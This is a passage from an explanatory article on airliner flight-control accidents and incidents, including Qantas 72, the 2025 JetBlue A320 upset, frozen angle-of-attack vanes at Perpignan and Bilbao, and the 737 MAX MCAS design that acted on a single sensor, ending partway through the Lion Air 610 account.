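Averaging also kept the false reading from disabling the high angle-of-attack protection. The PRIMs were designed to switch to alternate law, which lacks this protection, if they calculated an angle above 30°. Sensor 1's reading of 50.6° was well above this limit, but its average with the healthy sensor's reading was below it, so normal law stayed active and the protection acted on the average.

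### Why the other computers did not prevent it

Each PRIM has two channels that perform the same calculations, one to issue commands and the other to check them. On Qantas 72 the channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times, so their holds also ended at different times and they briefly calculated different elevator positions. PRIM 1 treated the difference as a fault and stopped controlling the elevators about two seconds into the first dive.

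Transferring control to another PRIM could not remove the cause, because all three used the same rule and received the same false data. During the second dive, further mismatches left no PRIM able to run normal law, so the aircraft changed to alternate law. That change removed high angle-of-attack protection, which helps explain why the elevators moved only about half as far as in the first dive.

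Airbus had separate teams write the software for the two channels to keep a programming mistake from affecting both. However, the teams worked from the same specification, which contained the gap, so both channels could implement it perfectly and still accept the spike.

### Altitude labelled as angle of attack

The spikes mostly repeated a few values, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. Nearly all the false angles in the first 12 minutes were exactly 50.625°, and later ones were 16.875° or 5.625°.

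The explanation probably lies in how an ADIRU sends data. It packs each measurement into a 32-bit message. Eight of those bits form a label that identifies the quantity, and 19 are available for its value. Two others show whether the data is valid. The same pattern of value bits means different things under different labels:

| Bit | Value if the label is altitude | Value if the label is angle of attack |
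|---|---|---|
| 27 | 32,768 ft | 45° |
| 26 | 16,384 ft | 22.5° |
| 25 | 8,192 ft | 11.25° |
| 24 | 4,096 ft | 5.625° |

At 37,000 feet, bits 27 and 24 are set and represent 36,864 feet, while lower-order bits represent the remaining 136 feet. With an angle-of-attack label, the same two bits represent 45° + 5.625°, or 50.625°. The recorder did not store the lower-order bits of the angle.

The same calculation works for the first spike of 16.875°, which occurred at 12,492 feet. Bits 25 and 24 together represent 12,288 feet or 16.875°, depending on the label.

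The ATSB concluded that the unit's central processor had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The strongest evidence is that 88% of the false Mach numbers exactly matched the altitude at the time. The false angle-of attack values matched less consistently. One spike of 50.625° came after the aircraft had begun its descent, and the later spikes of 16.875° did not match the current altitude. The processor may sometimes have used an old value, but the investigators could not establish the exact mechanism.

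A mislabelled message could easily appear valid to the receiving computers. Each message carries a parity bit, which reveals some transmission errors, but the ADIRU added this bit after the processor had put the label and value together. The parity bit could therefore be correct even if the message's contents were wrong.

The ADIRU's self-tests did not catch the problem because none of them checked for this kind of error in air data. The unit detected that its inertial data was bad and marked most of it as invalid, but it continued to send most of the air data, including the spikes, as valid.

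### The trigger was never found

When technicians switched the unit off and on again, it worked normally. The investigators then took it apart, tested its modules separately and exposed it to rapid changes of temperature and vibration. They also tested another unit of the same model with electromagnetic interference at about 2.5 times the power in the design specification. None of this reproduced the failure or revealed a relevant fault.

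Investigators also considered whether radio transmissions from a naval communications station near Learmonth had interfered with the aircraft. In May 2009, they fitted the same A330 with sensors and flew it near the station for about two hours while the station was operating. According to *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report by the ATSB, the flight data showed nothing abnormal.

The remaining candidate was a single event effect, a change in an electronic component caused by one particle striking it. Radiation from the Sun and from outside the solar system constantly hits the upper atmosphere and creates showers of particles, including neutrons. A neutron that hits a memory chip or processor can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the component. Restarting the equipment clears the error.

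The unit's recovery after a restart is consistent with a particle strike, but also with many other temporary faults. The ATSB found too little evidence to confirm or exclude a strike. It considered software errors, hardware faults, the physical environment and electromagnetic interference unlikely causes. It concluded that some rare event had probably triggered a weakness in the processor's hardware.

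### How rare was the failure?

Investigators found three cases of this ADIRU failure in more than 128 million hours of operation. All three occurred on Qantas A330s off Western Australia, though far from one another. The aircraft pitched down only on the flight of 7 October 2008.

Two of the three failures involved the same unit, which had also sent false data on the same aircraft in September 2006, two years before the accident. It had run for about 30,000 hours, so its failure rate was roughly one per 15,000 hours, nearly 3,000 times the average. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they support the ATSB's view that a small number of units were unusually susceptible.

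Qantas could not easily have noticed the repetition. Its maintenance database recorded a unit's serial number only when engineers removed the unit from the aircraft, and a unit's history omitted faults that had not led to its removal. The ATSB found these procedures consistent with normal industry practice. Most ADIRU faults reported by Qantas A330 crews also disappeared before engineers could find a cause, so a unit that worked again after a restart did not stand out.

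### Why the ATSB considered the risk acceptable

The ATSB classed the flaw's effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". Twelve serious injuries among the 315 people aboard fit the definition of a hazardous failure, but the more important question was whether the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

A sudden dive would have been most dangerous near the ground, but the design made one there very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection acted only after the value had stayed high for two seconds, and the PRIMs would already have rejected the source of any spike longer than one second. Anti pitch-up compensation worked only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear retracted. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet at normal approach speeds, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did not react.

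The limit for a hazardous failure is one per ten million flight hours. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one such dive, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the ATSB found that the rate was within the limit.

That conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because it relies on a single event. One dive in 28 million hours is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour for this type of failure. A design that met that target would have had less than a 3% chance of producing even one case in those hours.

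Airbus's safety assessment had wrongly concluded that no failure of a single ADIRU could cause such a dive. The aircraft still met the official risk limit, but only because this kind of ADIRU failure was so rare.

### How the flaw passed the reviews

The A330's original angle-of-attack rule came from the A320 and had no 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of the closely related A340, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct reading on the left. Airbus added the hold when it redesigned the rule to deal with this problem.

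Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old angle during a manoeuvre. It therefore required the PRIMs to take a new reading before they could start another hold. This sensible precaution also created the moment at which a false reading could enter.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had anticipated a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. But it identified only one way for false angle-of-attack data to cause such a command, which was for two ADRs to send similar wrong angles at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of this as less than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

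The engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit. They knew that these occurred on many flights, but in their experience there were very few per flight, and the rule handled isolated spikes correctly. The ADIRU manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes that the unit failed to detect. Each company's analysis could therefore seem complete, even though neither covered the combination that caused the dives.

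Testing did not reveal the problem. Airbus used simulators, test benches and test flights, but it could not try every possible pattern of inputs. Someone would have had to think of testing two spikes with almost exactly the spacing that triggered the fault. The regulators were also unlikely to find it, because they normally saw the final design and did not look closely at a change of this kind unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

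The software did what its specification required, and Airbus had developed it to the strictest standard then in force. The ATSB notes that software problems in accidents usually come from incomplete requirements rather than faulty code. It also found very little research on how engineers review designs for safety, or on what makes them overlook a possible failure. This lack of research is a weakness because a safety assessment can only calculate the probability of failures that someone has thought of.

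### How Airbus fixed it

Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for switching off the faulty unit. From 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, crews of A330s with this make of ADIRU had to switch off both halves of a unit if the aircraft reported an inertial fault. Airbus revised the procedure twice, the second time after a similar failure on another Qantas A330 that December. Under the second revision, crews also always had to turn the unit's rotary selector to "off".

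The permanent fix was new PRIM software, which Qantas had installed on all its A330s by November 2009. According to an ATSB (2011) notice on the safety issue, the software still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It adds checks on whether the three angles agree and monitors each sensor for inconsistent or oscillating readings over time. If it finds a problem, the PRIMs reject that sensor's ADR for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft suppresses false stall warnings from the rejected source.

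Monitoring over time matters most for a fault like the one on Qantas 72. Under the old rule, a sensor could produce dozens of errors and remain in use, as long as none lasted more than a second. The new rule can reject such a sensor based on its pattern of errors.

Latching, or permanently rejecting a unit, would have helped on Qantas 72. ADR 1 seemed to recover after every spike, and the computers wrongly kept using its data. With two healthy units still available, the aircraft would have lost very little if the computers had permanently rejected the third. On Air France 447, by contrast, permanent rejection left the aircraft without stall protection after its probes had recovered.

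The ADIRU's manufacturer also changed the unit's self-tests to make them more likely to detect the failure, but it could not remove the cause because nobody had found it.

### The JetBlue A320 in 2025

Another Airbus pitched down without a command from the crew on 30 October 2025. US investigators wrote that JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather (Adam Report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025*, 2026). The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings the NTSB published on 29 January 2026 (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*). The crew diverted to Tampa.

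The suspected fault was in one of the A320's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). According to AeroInside, JetBlue told the FAA that its technical staff had identified ELAC 2 as the cause and that engineers had replaced it. Unlike on Qantas 72, the autopilot stayed engaged. According to the preliminary notice in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and a switchover between ELACs was the likely cause.

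Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. The incident led to a worldwide grounding of the affected A320-family aircraft until airlines upgraded them, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. An airworthiness directive also barred airlines from putting an affected ELAC back on an aircraft after the modification.

Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales. Their lawyers question the radiation explanation because the BEA's notice mentions only a switchover between computers. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data might cause one computer to hand over to another. But the notice is brief and preliminary, and neither it nor the replacement of ELAC 2 establishes that radiation was responsible.

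None of these accounts attributes the 2025 dive to false or conflicting air data. The 2008 and 2025 events would feel similar to passengers, and a particle strike is a possible trigger for both, but they call for different defences. Better voting between sensors would have prevented the dives on Qantas 72, but it would not help if a computer received correct readings and then corrupted them. That requires protection within the computer, such as error-correcting memory, and a separate check on its commands before they move the elevators.

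## What happens when the sensors that agree are the wrong ones?

When two of three sensors share a fault, they outvote the correct one. On Qantas 72 only one unit was faulty, and the two healthy ones could have outvoted it. In the BEA's study of airspeed failures, two crews re-engaged the autopilot when the speeds matched but were false. Ice seldom blocks two pitot probes equally for long, but frozen angle-of-attack vanes can give matching readings for hours.

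### How the correct sensor loses the vote

Airliners in the Airbus A320 family have three angle-of-attack vanes, each connected to its own ADR. The elevator aileron computers (ELACs) compare the three angles. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), describe the rule in an interim report on an A321 incident near Bilbao:

1. Calculate the mean of the three angles.
2. If one angle differs from the mean by more than a threshold, reject the ADR that supplied it.
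3. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 both remain, use only their angles in the control law.

Suppose vanes 1 and 2 have frozen at 4.5° and vane 3 still follows the airflow. The BFU does not give the threshold, so this example assumes 1.5°.

| True angle (vane 3) | Vanes 1 and 2 | Mean | Vanes 1 and 2 differ from the mean by | Vane 3 differs from the mean by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5° | 4.5° | 4.5° | 0° | 0° | All accepted |
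| 3.0° | 4.5° | 4.0° | 0.5° | 1.0° | All accepted |
| 2.0° | 4.5° | 3.7° | 0.8° | 1.7° | ADR 3 rejected |
| 8.0° | 4.5° | 5.7° | 1.2° | 2.3° | ADR 3 rejected |

If the true and frozen angles differ by d, vane 3 is 2d/3 from the mean and the frozen vanes are d/3 from it. Vane 3, the correct one, therefore crosses any threshold first and is rejected. The median would not help either. The two remaining angles match, so the aircraft stays in normal law.

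A frozen vane is also hard to catch because its reading is correct when it freezes. The error grows only as the aircraft's real angle changes, so there is no sudden jump for a monitor to detect.

Frozen angle-of-attack sensors that agree with each other have caused two opposite problems. If the real angle of attack rises well above the frozen reading, the protection does not act when the wing is about to stall. If the angle at which the protection begins falls below the frozen reading, the protection pushes the nose down even though the wing is far from stalling.

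### Perpignan, 2008: the protection that never acted

On 27 November 2008, an A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, for a series of checks before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. An Air New Zealand pilot was in the cockpit with the two XL Airways pilots. Three Air New Zealand engineers and a New Zealand aviation official were also on board.

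Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed dust off the aircraft after repainting it. The maintenance manual calls for tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors, but the workers left the sensors unprotected, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the vanes have heaters but the inside of the sensor body does not, so the water froze on the bearings soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) report in *Hands across the sea* that a high-pressure jet can force enough water into a sensor to block it when the water freezes.

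Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces passages from the BEA's final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010). According to those passages, two angle-of-attack vanes stopped at local angles of 4.2° and 3.8°, both normal for cruise. Sensor 3 was still working 40 minutes later.

The crew received no alert about the vanes, but there was an indirect clue. One set of computers estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while the flight management system calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two figures diverged, and the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, appeared on a cockpit control unit. The crew did not notice it. Comparing the two weights had revealed a fault that comparing the vanes with one another could not, although the message referred to the weight rather than the sensors.

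One of the planned checks was to slow down until the angle-of-attack protection took over and kept the aircraft from stalling. Airbus test crews do this at about 14,000 feet, after reviewing the minimum speeds so that they know when to stop. The XL Airways pilots had no training for such flights. After an air traffic controller refused their request to manoeuvre in busy airspace, they were fitting the checks in where they could. They began this one at about 4,000 feet, during an approach, without calling out the minimum speeds.

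The displayed speed limits were wrong too, because computers derive them from the current airspeed and angle of attack. A simplified version of the calculation is

V_limit = V · √((α − α₀) / (α_limit − α₀))

where α is the measured angle and α₀ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift. Normally α rises as the aircraft slows in level flight, the two changes cancel out, and V_limit stays the same. If α is frozen, V_limit is always the same fraction of the current speed. With a fraction of 0.6, for example, the display would show a limit of 90 knots at 150 knots, and 60 knots at 100. The BEA found that the displayed limits were indeed too low and directly proportional to the airspeed. However much the crew slowed down, the limit stayed below them.

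| Time (UTC) | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:44:30 | 136 kt | The aircraft levels off at 3,000 feet; the stabiliser is 4.4° nose-up |
| 15:44:58 | 107 kt | The correct minimum speed, at which the protection should have held the aircraft |
| 15:45:05 | 99 kt | The stall warning sounds; the stabiliser is at its nose-up stop, 11.2° |
| 15:45:15 | 100 kt | Normal law changes to direct law |
| 15:45:20 | 138 kt | The wings are nearly level and the nose is 7° up |
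| 15:45:40 | Not given | The nose is 52° up; the abnormal attitudes law takes over |
| 15:46:07 | 263 kt | The recording ends at about 340 feet |

### The trim and the late change of law

The failed protection also affected the horizontal stabiliser. As an A320 slows, automatic trim moves the stabiliser nose-up so that the elevators do not have to hold the nose up. Angle-of-attack protection normally stops this trimming when it activates. In this case it never activated, so the stabiliser moved all the way to its stop.

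Sensor 3 triggered the stall warning at close to the correct angle. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, as his training required, and within 15 seconds the aircraft had almost recovered.

By then, however, the rolling and pitching had made the measured airspeeds diverge. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the computers treated this as a failure of all three ADRs and switched from normal to direct law. Automatic trim does not work in direct law, so the stabiliser stayed at its stop. The message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" appeared, which meant that the pilots had to move the stabiliser with the trim wheel, but nobody did. The stabiliser, the full thrust and the rising speed together pushed the nose up, even with the stick fully forward. The nose reached 57° above the horizon and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the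 first stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

A change to alternate law when the vanes froze might well have prevented the accident, because the crew would have known there was no protection to test. Instead, the law changed 40 minutes later because of an airspeed disagreement, and the pilots lost automatic trim when they most needed it.

The frozen vanes alone do not explain the accident. If the crew had treated 107 knots as an absolute minimum, they would have stopped the check 8 knots before the stall warning. If they had flown it at 14,000 feet, they would have had far more room to recover. The BEA describes the flight as an improvised demonstration of the protections, and the pilots were relying on the same protections they were supposed to be checking.

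### Bilbao, 2014: the protection that acted without cause

A Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, near 19,500 feet and at −35 °C, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze. The angle of attack the computers used stayed at about 4.5° for the next hour and a half.

In normal law, the A321's protection begins to act at an angle of attack called "alpha prot", while "alpha max" is the largest angle a pilot can command with the stick fully back. Both decrease as Mach number rises, so alpha prot dropped below the frozen reading as the aircraft accelerated in the climb.

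The commander saw the band that marks alpha prot rising unusually quickly on the speed scale. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute so that the aircraft could speed up. The higher Mach number made the problem worse, although speeding up would have been the right response to low speed.

The protection takes over when the measured angle reaches alpha prot if the autopilot is off, but only at 1° above alpha prot if it is on. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot just below 31,000 feet, alpha prot was 4.2°, alpha max was 5.8° and the frozen reading was 4.5°, so the protection became active at once.

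With the protection active, the stick's position sets a target angle of attack, from alpha prot with the stick released to alpha max with it fully back. The computers lowered the nose to reduce the measured angle from 4.5° to 4.2°. The real angle changed but the vanes did not move, so the computers kept pushing the nose down.

If the target changes evenly with stick movement, pulling the stick about a fifth of the way back would have been enough at first, because 4.5° is about a fifth of the way from 4.2° to 5.8°. But as the aircraft descended and accelerated, both reference angles fell and the pilots needed to pull harder. Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, yet the nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it. The rate of descent reached 4,000 feet per minute.

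About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot said the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. The aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet. It was flying at Mach 0.79 and needed about two-thirds back stick to stay level.

If alpha max had fallen below 4.5°, even full back stick would have commanded an angle of attack smaller than the frozen reading, and the nose would have kept dropping. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No. 2015-0135R3* (2018) confirms that in the worst case a pilot could not stop the dive with the stick.

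The ELACs rejected ADR 3 about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Its vane was the only one giving a correct angle.

### How the crew got out of normal law

The aircraft was stable at 27,000 feet, but the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back. The autopilot would not engage, and the active protection limited nose-up trim. The crew checked the airspeed against the pitch and thrust tables and found it correct. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook, and resetting two of the flight control computers did not help.

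The aircraft had automatically sent the readings from all three vanes to the airline's technicians, and the crew now asked the technicians for help by text message. The onboard fault log wrongly listed sensor 3, the healthy one, as faulty. At 08:36 local time, on the technicians' advice, the crew switched off ADR 3. Nothing changed, because the ELACs had already rejected it, and the crew switched it back on.

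At 08:52, after looking at the angles, the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen at too high a value. They advised switching off ADRs 1 and 2 if the problem continued, and warned that this would put the aircraft in alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 might be enough.

The crew switched off ADR 2 at 08:59. This left the ELACs with only one acceptable ADR, so they changed to alternate law, which removed the false protection. The commander no longer had to hold the stick back, and automatic trim and the autopilot worked again. By then, the pilots had spent 55 minutes counteracting a protection against a stall that did not exist. They landed safely at their destination at 09:49.

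Air France 447 lost a protection that might have helped it. The A321 was in danger because it stayed in normal law, and its crew regained proper control by deliberately giving up protection. The same degradation rule contributed to both problems, because the computers change law when sensors disagree but cannot directly check whether the readings are correct.

### The emergency directives

Airbus sent operators a new procedure on 8 December 2014, about a month after the incident, and EASA made it mandatory the next day through an emergency airworthiness directive. Airlines had to add the procedure to their flight manuals and inform all crews before the next flight. Airbus and EASA issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340, and the FAA followed. AINonline's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) described the original event as "a benign occurrence", but the BFU classed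 it as a serious incident.

The procedure is for pilots to switch off two of the three ADRs if the false protection activates. They do not have to work out which vanes have frozen, because normal law cannot operate with only one ADR. However, they lose angle-of-attack protection and have only one ADR for airspeed, with no other to compare it with.

Both the failure and the remedy had precedents. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014), published seven months before the Bilbao incident, describes a flight on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked in the climb. The autopilot disconnected and the protection activated as Mach number increased. A thread on a pilots' forum, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), shows that Airbus had already issued a bulletin for some A320s with the same remedy of leaving only one ADR on.

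The sensors on that earlier flight had conical mounting plates, and in 2013 EASA ordered airlines to replace conical plates on the A320 family with flat ones. This dealt with one possible cause of blockage, but a blockage from another cause could still make the protection push the nose down, and the Bilbao crew had no procedure for it.

### New sensors

The manufacturer examined all three A321 sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. EASA nevertheless concluded that certain sensors from UTC Aerospace, which had made those on the A321, and some older Sextant/Thomson models seemed more vulnerable to harsh conditions than the latest Thales model, which Thales had designed to perform better in heavy rain.

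In 2015, EASA ordered airlines to replace the vulnerable sensors within four to 22 months, depending on the aircraft and sensor. On aircraft with UTC sensors, the order applied to the captain's and first officer's positions. One UTC model could remain in the standby position.

An aircraft whose three sensors are of two makes is less likely to lose them all to the same weakness, although EASA does not give this as a reason. The benefit is limited because the protection relies mainly on the captain's and first officer's sensors, which are still of the same make.

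Sensors can also share a fault through their electrical supply. Airbus' *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements* (2026) includes a modification that separates the power supplies of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 3.

### Detecting a frozen pair

Better sensors make a double blockage less likely, but the aircraft also needs a way to detect one. In 2016 the FAA required new ELAC software for the A320 family with improved monitoring for blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. By 2018, EASA allowed airlines to remove the emergency procedure from the flight manuals of aircraft with suitable software and sensors.

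The regulators do not explain how the monitoring works. In *A320 AOA*, Rocket3837 (2023) asked other pilots about a new alert, and one replied that the computers check each vane against the load factor. According to that pilot, rejecting one vane has little effect, but rejecting two puts the aircraft in alternate law. This account is unofficial, but the principle makes sense. At a given speed, an aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to produce more lift, so a vane that does not move when the load factor rises is probably stuck.

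Suppose the wing produces no lift at an angle of attack of −2° and the aircraft is flying level at 2.5°. A 1.2 g manoeuvre needs 20% more lift, so the angle must increase by about 0.9°. A working vane will show this increase, but a frozen one will not, even if it agrees with a second vane frozen at the same angle.

The check is much weaker in smooth flight. Shortly before the Bilbao dive, the A321 was in a turn with 15° of bank, which increases the load factor by only 3.5%. In this example, the angle would change by less than 0.2°, which would be hard to distinguish from turbulence and measurement error.

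Airbus also had difficulty making the monitoring reliable on the A330. EASA first required improved flight control software in 2015. Its *AD 2017-0246R1* then ordered a further upgrade because the new software had failed to detect some blockages. *AD 2019-0028* (2019) required another set of software versions for the same reason.

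## Why did the 737 MAX act on a single angle-of-attack sensor?

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose. Until 2020, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down based on the reading from just one of them. Boeing accepted this because it expected pilots to recognise and correct a false activation within seconds.

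On Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, the left vane gave a false high reading while the right one worked normally. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response, and the pilots eventually lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous-generation 737 NG and sit higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), this makes the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as a tight turn at high speed or the approach to a stall. US regulations require a heavier pull in those situations, which makes it harder for a pilot to reach a stall without noticing.

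MCAS supplied the missing force by moving the horizontal stabiliser slightly nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to hold the same angle. Unlike Airbus's angle-of-attack protection, it set no maximum angle and could not guarantee against a stall. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX feel like the NG, because airlines could then move pilots from one to the other without simulator training. It built MCAS into the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabiliser on the NG, and did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

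### How one command could become many

MCAS activated when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with Mach number. It then moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, by up to 2.5° at low speed and less at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect. The full 2.5° took about nine seconds.

Pilots could interrupt an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser. But MCAS reset when they released the switches. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, it issued another full command, regardless of the stabiliser's position. If a faulty vane kept reading high, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

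A brief correction could therefore be worse than none. If the pilots had left the trim switches alone, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser once and stopped. A short press allowed MCAS to move it again but might undo only part of the previous movement.

If the stabiliser moves 2.5° nose-down each time and the pilot takes five seconds to trim back 1°, it is 4.5° out of position after three rounds, which take a little under a minute. A pilot can stay in control by fully reversing every command, but has to keep doing so.

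Pulling on the column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. According to the FAA, several MCAS commands could put the stabiliser so far out of position that the elevators could no longer compensate. Pilots could stop MCAS completely with two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim motor. They then had to turn a wheel beside their seats to move the stabiliser by hand.

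### Two vanes and no comparison

The MAX has two flight control computers, and only one ran MCAS at a time. That computer used the angle-of-attack vane on its own side and did not compare its reading with the other vane's, so the second vane provided no protection against a fault in the first.

The computer that processed the vane's signal could detect some electrical faults, such as a broken wire, and mark the data as invalid, but it could not detect a bent, broken or wrongly calibrated vane if the circuit still worked. The FAA calls the incorrect readings from such a vane "valid erroneous" data.

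Comparing the two vanes' readings would have revealed the fault, but not which vane had it. Each reading is the real angle plus that vane's error, so subtracting one from the other cancels the real angle and leaves only the difference between the errors. A large difference means that at least one vane is wrong. If the left vane reads 25° and the right one 4°, the left may be 21° too high or the right 21° too low.

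MCAS could have stopped working whenever the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. This would not have required identifying the faulty vane, which takes more information, such as a reading from a third vane or an estimate of what the angle should be at that moment.

Suppose, for illustration, that each vane independently develops a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours.

| Rule | Chance of a false activation per hour | Chance of losing MCAS per hour |
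|---|---|---|
| Use one vane | 1 in 100,000 | None from this fault |
| Act if either vane reads high | 1 in 50,000 | None from this fault |
| Act only if the vanes agree | About 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

Requiring the sensors to agree nearly eliminates false activations but makes MCAS unavailable more often. Losing stall protection could be serious on an Airbus, but losing MCAS matters little on the MAX. Without it, the column feels lighter than the rules allow in situations that airline pilots rarely encounter. After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft with and without MCAS and found that its basic stall characteristics met the requirements either way.

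### Why Boeing accepted one sensor

An early version of MCAS activated only if both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading in ordinary flight would not have triggered it. This version could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6°. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near the stall, and raised the limit to 2.5°. Boeing also dropped the load factor condition, because the load factor stays at about 1 g in a slow approach to a stall. This left MCAS dependent on a single measurement, the angle of attack.

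Boeing classed a false activation in ordinary flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back, trim away the extra force and use the cutout switches if the movement continued. Boeing also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it expected pilots to restore the trim each time.

The severity classification of an MCAS failure largely determined how much redundancy the system needed. A single sensor can plausibly meet the limit for a major failure, but the requirements for hazardous and catastrophic failures are much stricter. By assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, Boeing could justify using a single sensor.

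Indonesia's accident investigators, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT), published their findings on Lion Air 610 in October 2019. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors. The KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. It also criticised an incomplete review of the other warnings that a faulty vane would set off. The same gap led the NTSB to ask for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots.

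A faulty angle-of-attack vane also sets off other warnings, which made the fault much harder to diagnose than Boeing's tests of MCAS suggested. The 737 uses angle of attack to correct its pressure measurements, so a bad vane corrupts the speed and altitude readings on that side. The pilots get alerts that their speeds and altitudes disagree, along with a false stall warning from the stick shaker, a motor that noisily vibrates the control column. All of this can start at take-off, before the flaps are up and MCAS can activate. By the time MCAS starts moving the stabiliser, the crew may already be working on an airspeed problem.

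Boeing's assumption had some basis, because pilots trained for a runaway stabiliser, meaning uncommanded movement of the trim. But they expected the movement to be continuous. MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds and stopped when a pilot trimmed, and the Speed Trim System also moved it routinely in manual flight. A crew could easily see each movement as another oddity rather than a runaway.

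### The flight before Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was about two months old. On 28 October 2018, after faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement was a used part that a repair company had calibrated wrongly, so it read about 21° too high. The KNKT could not establish that the engineer had properly done the installation test, which should have revealed the error.

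The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. The left stick shaker started during take-off and continued throughout the flight. The captain compared both sets of instruments with the standby display, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to lower the nose.

After several activations, the crew used the cutout switches. They briefly turned the electric trim back on, but the problem returned, so they switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit could help them work out the problem.

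The crew continued to Jakarta and landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements but not the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers therefore cleaned parts of the pressure system and an electrical connector but did not check the new angle-of-attack sensor. The KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) links the incomplete entry to the failure to fix the fault.

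After the crash the next morning, the FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures. One flight cannot support that conclusion, because a single success is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 5%, and this crew had a third pilot to help. The flight did show that the aircraft was controllable once the trim motor was off.

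### Lion Air 610

A different crew took off from Jakarta at 06:20 local time on 29 October, with 189 people on board. The left vane again read about 21° higher than the right, and the left stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off. The pilots also received alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not tell which displays were right.

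When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, and the captain trimmed back. The crew then extended the flaps again, which turned MCAS off, but they had no way of knowing that the flaps and MCAS were connected. A few minutes later they retracted the flaps, and MCAS resumed its nose-down commands.

For about six minutes, the captain countered each MCAS command with nose-up trim and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, while the first officer looked for the right checklist and talked to air traffic control. MCAS activated more than 20 times in all. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

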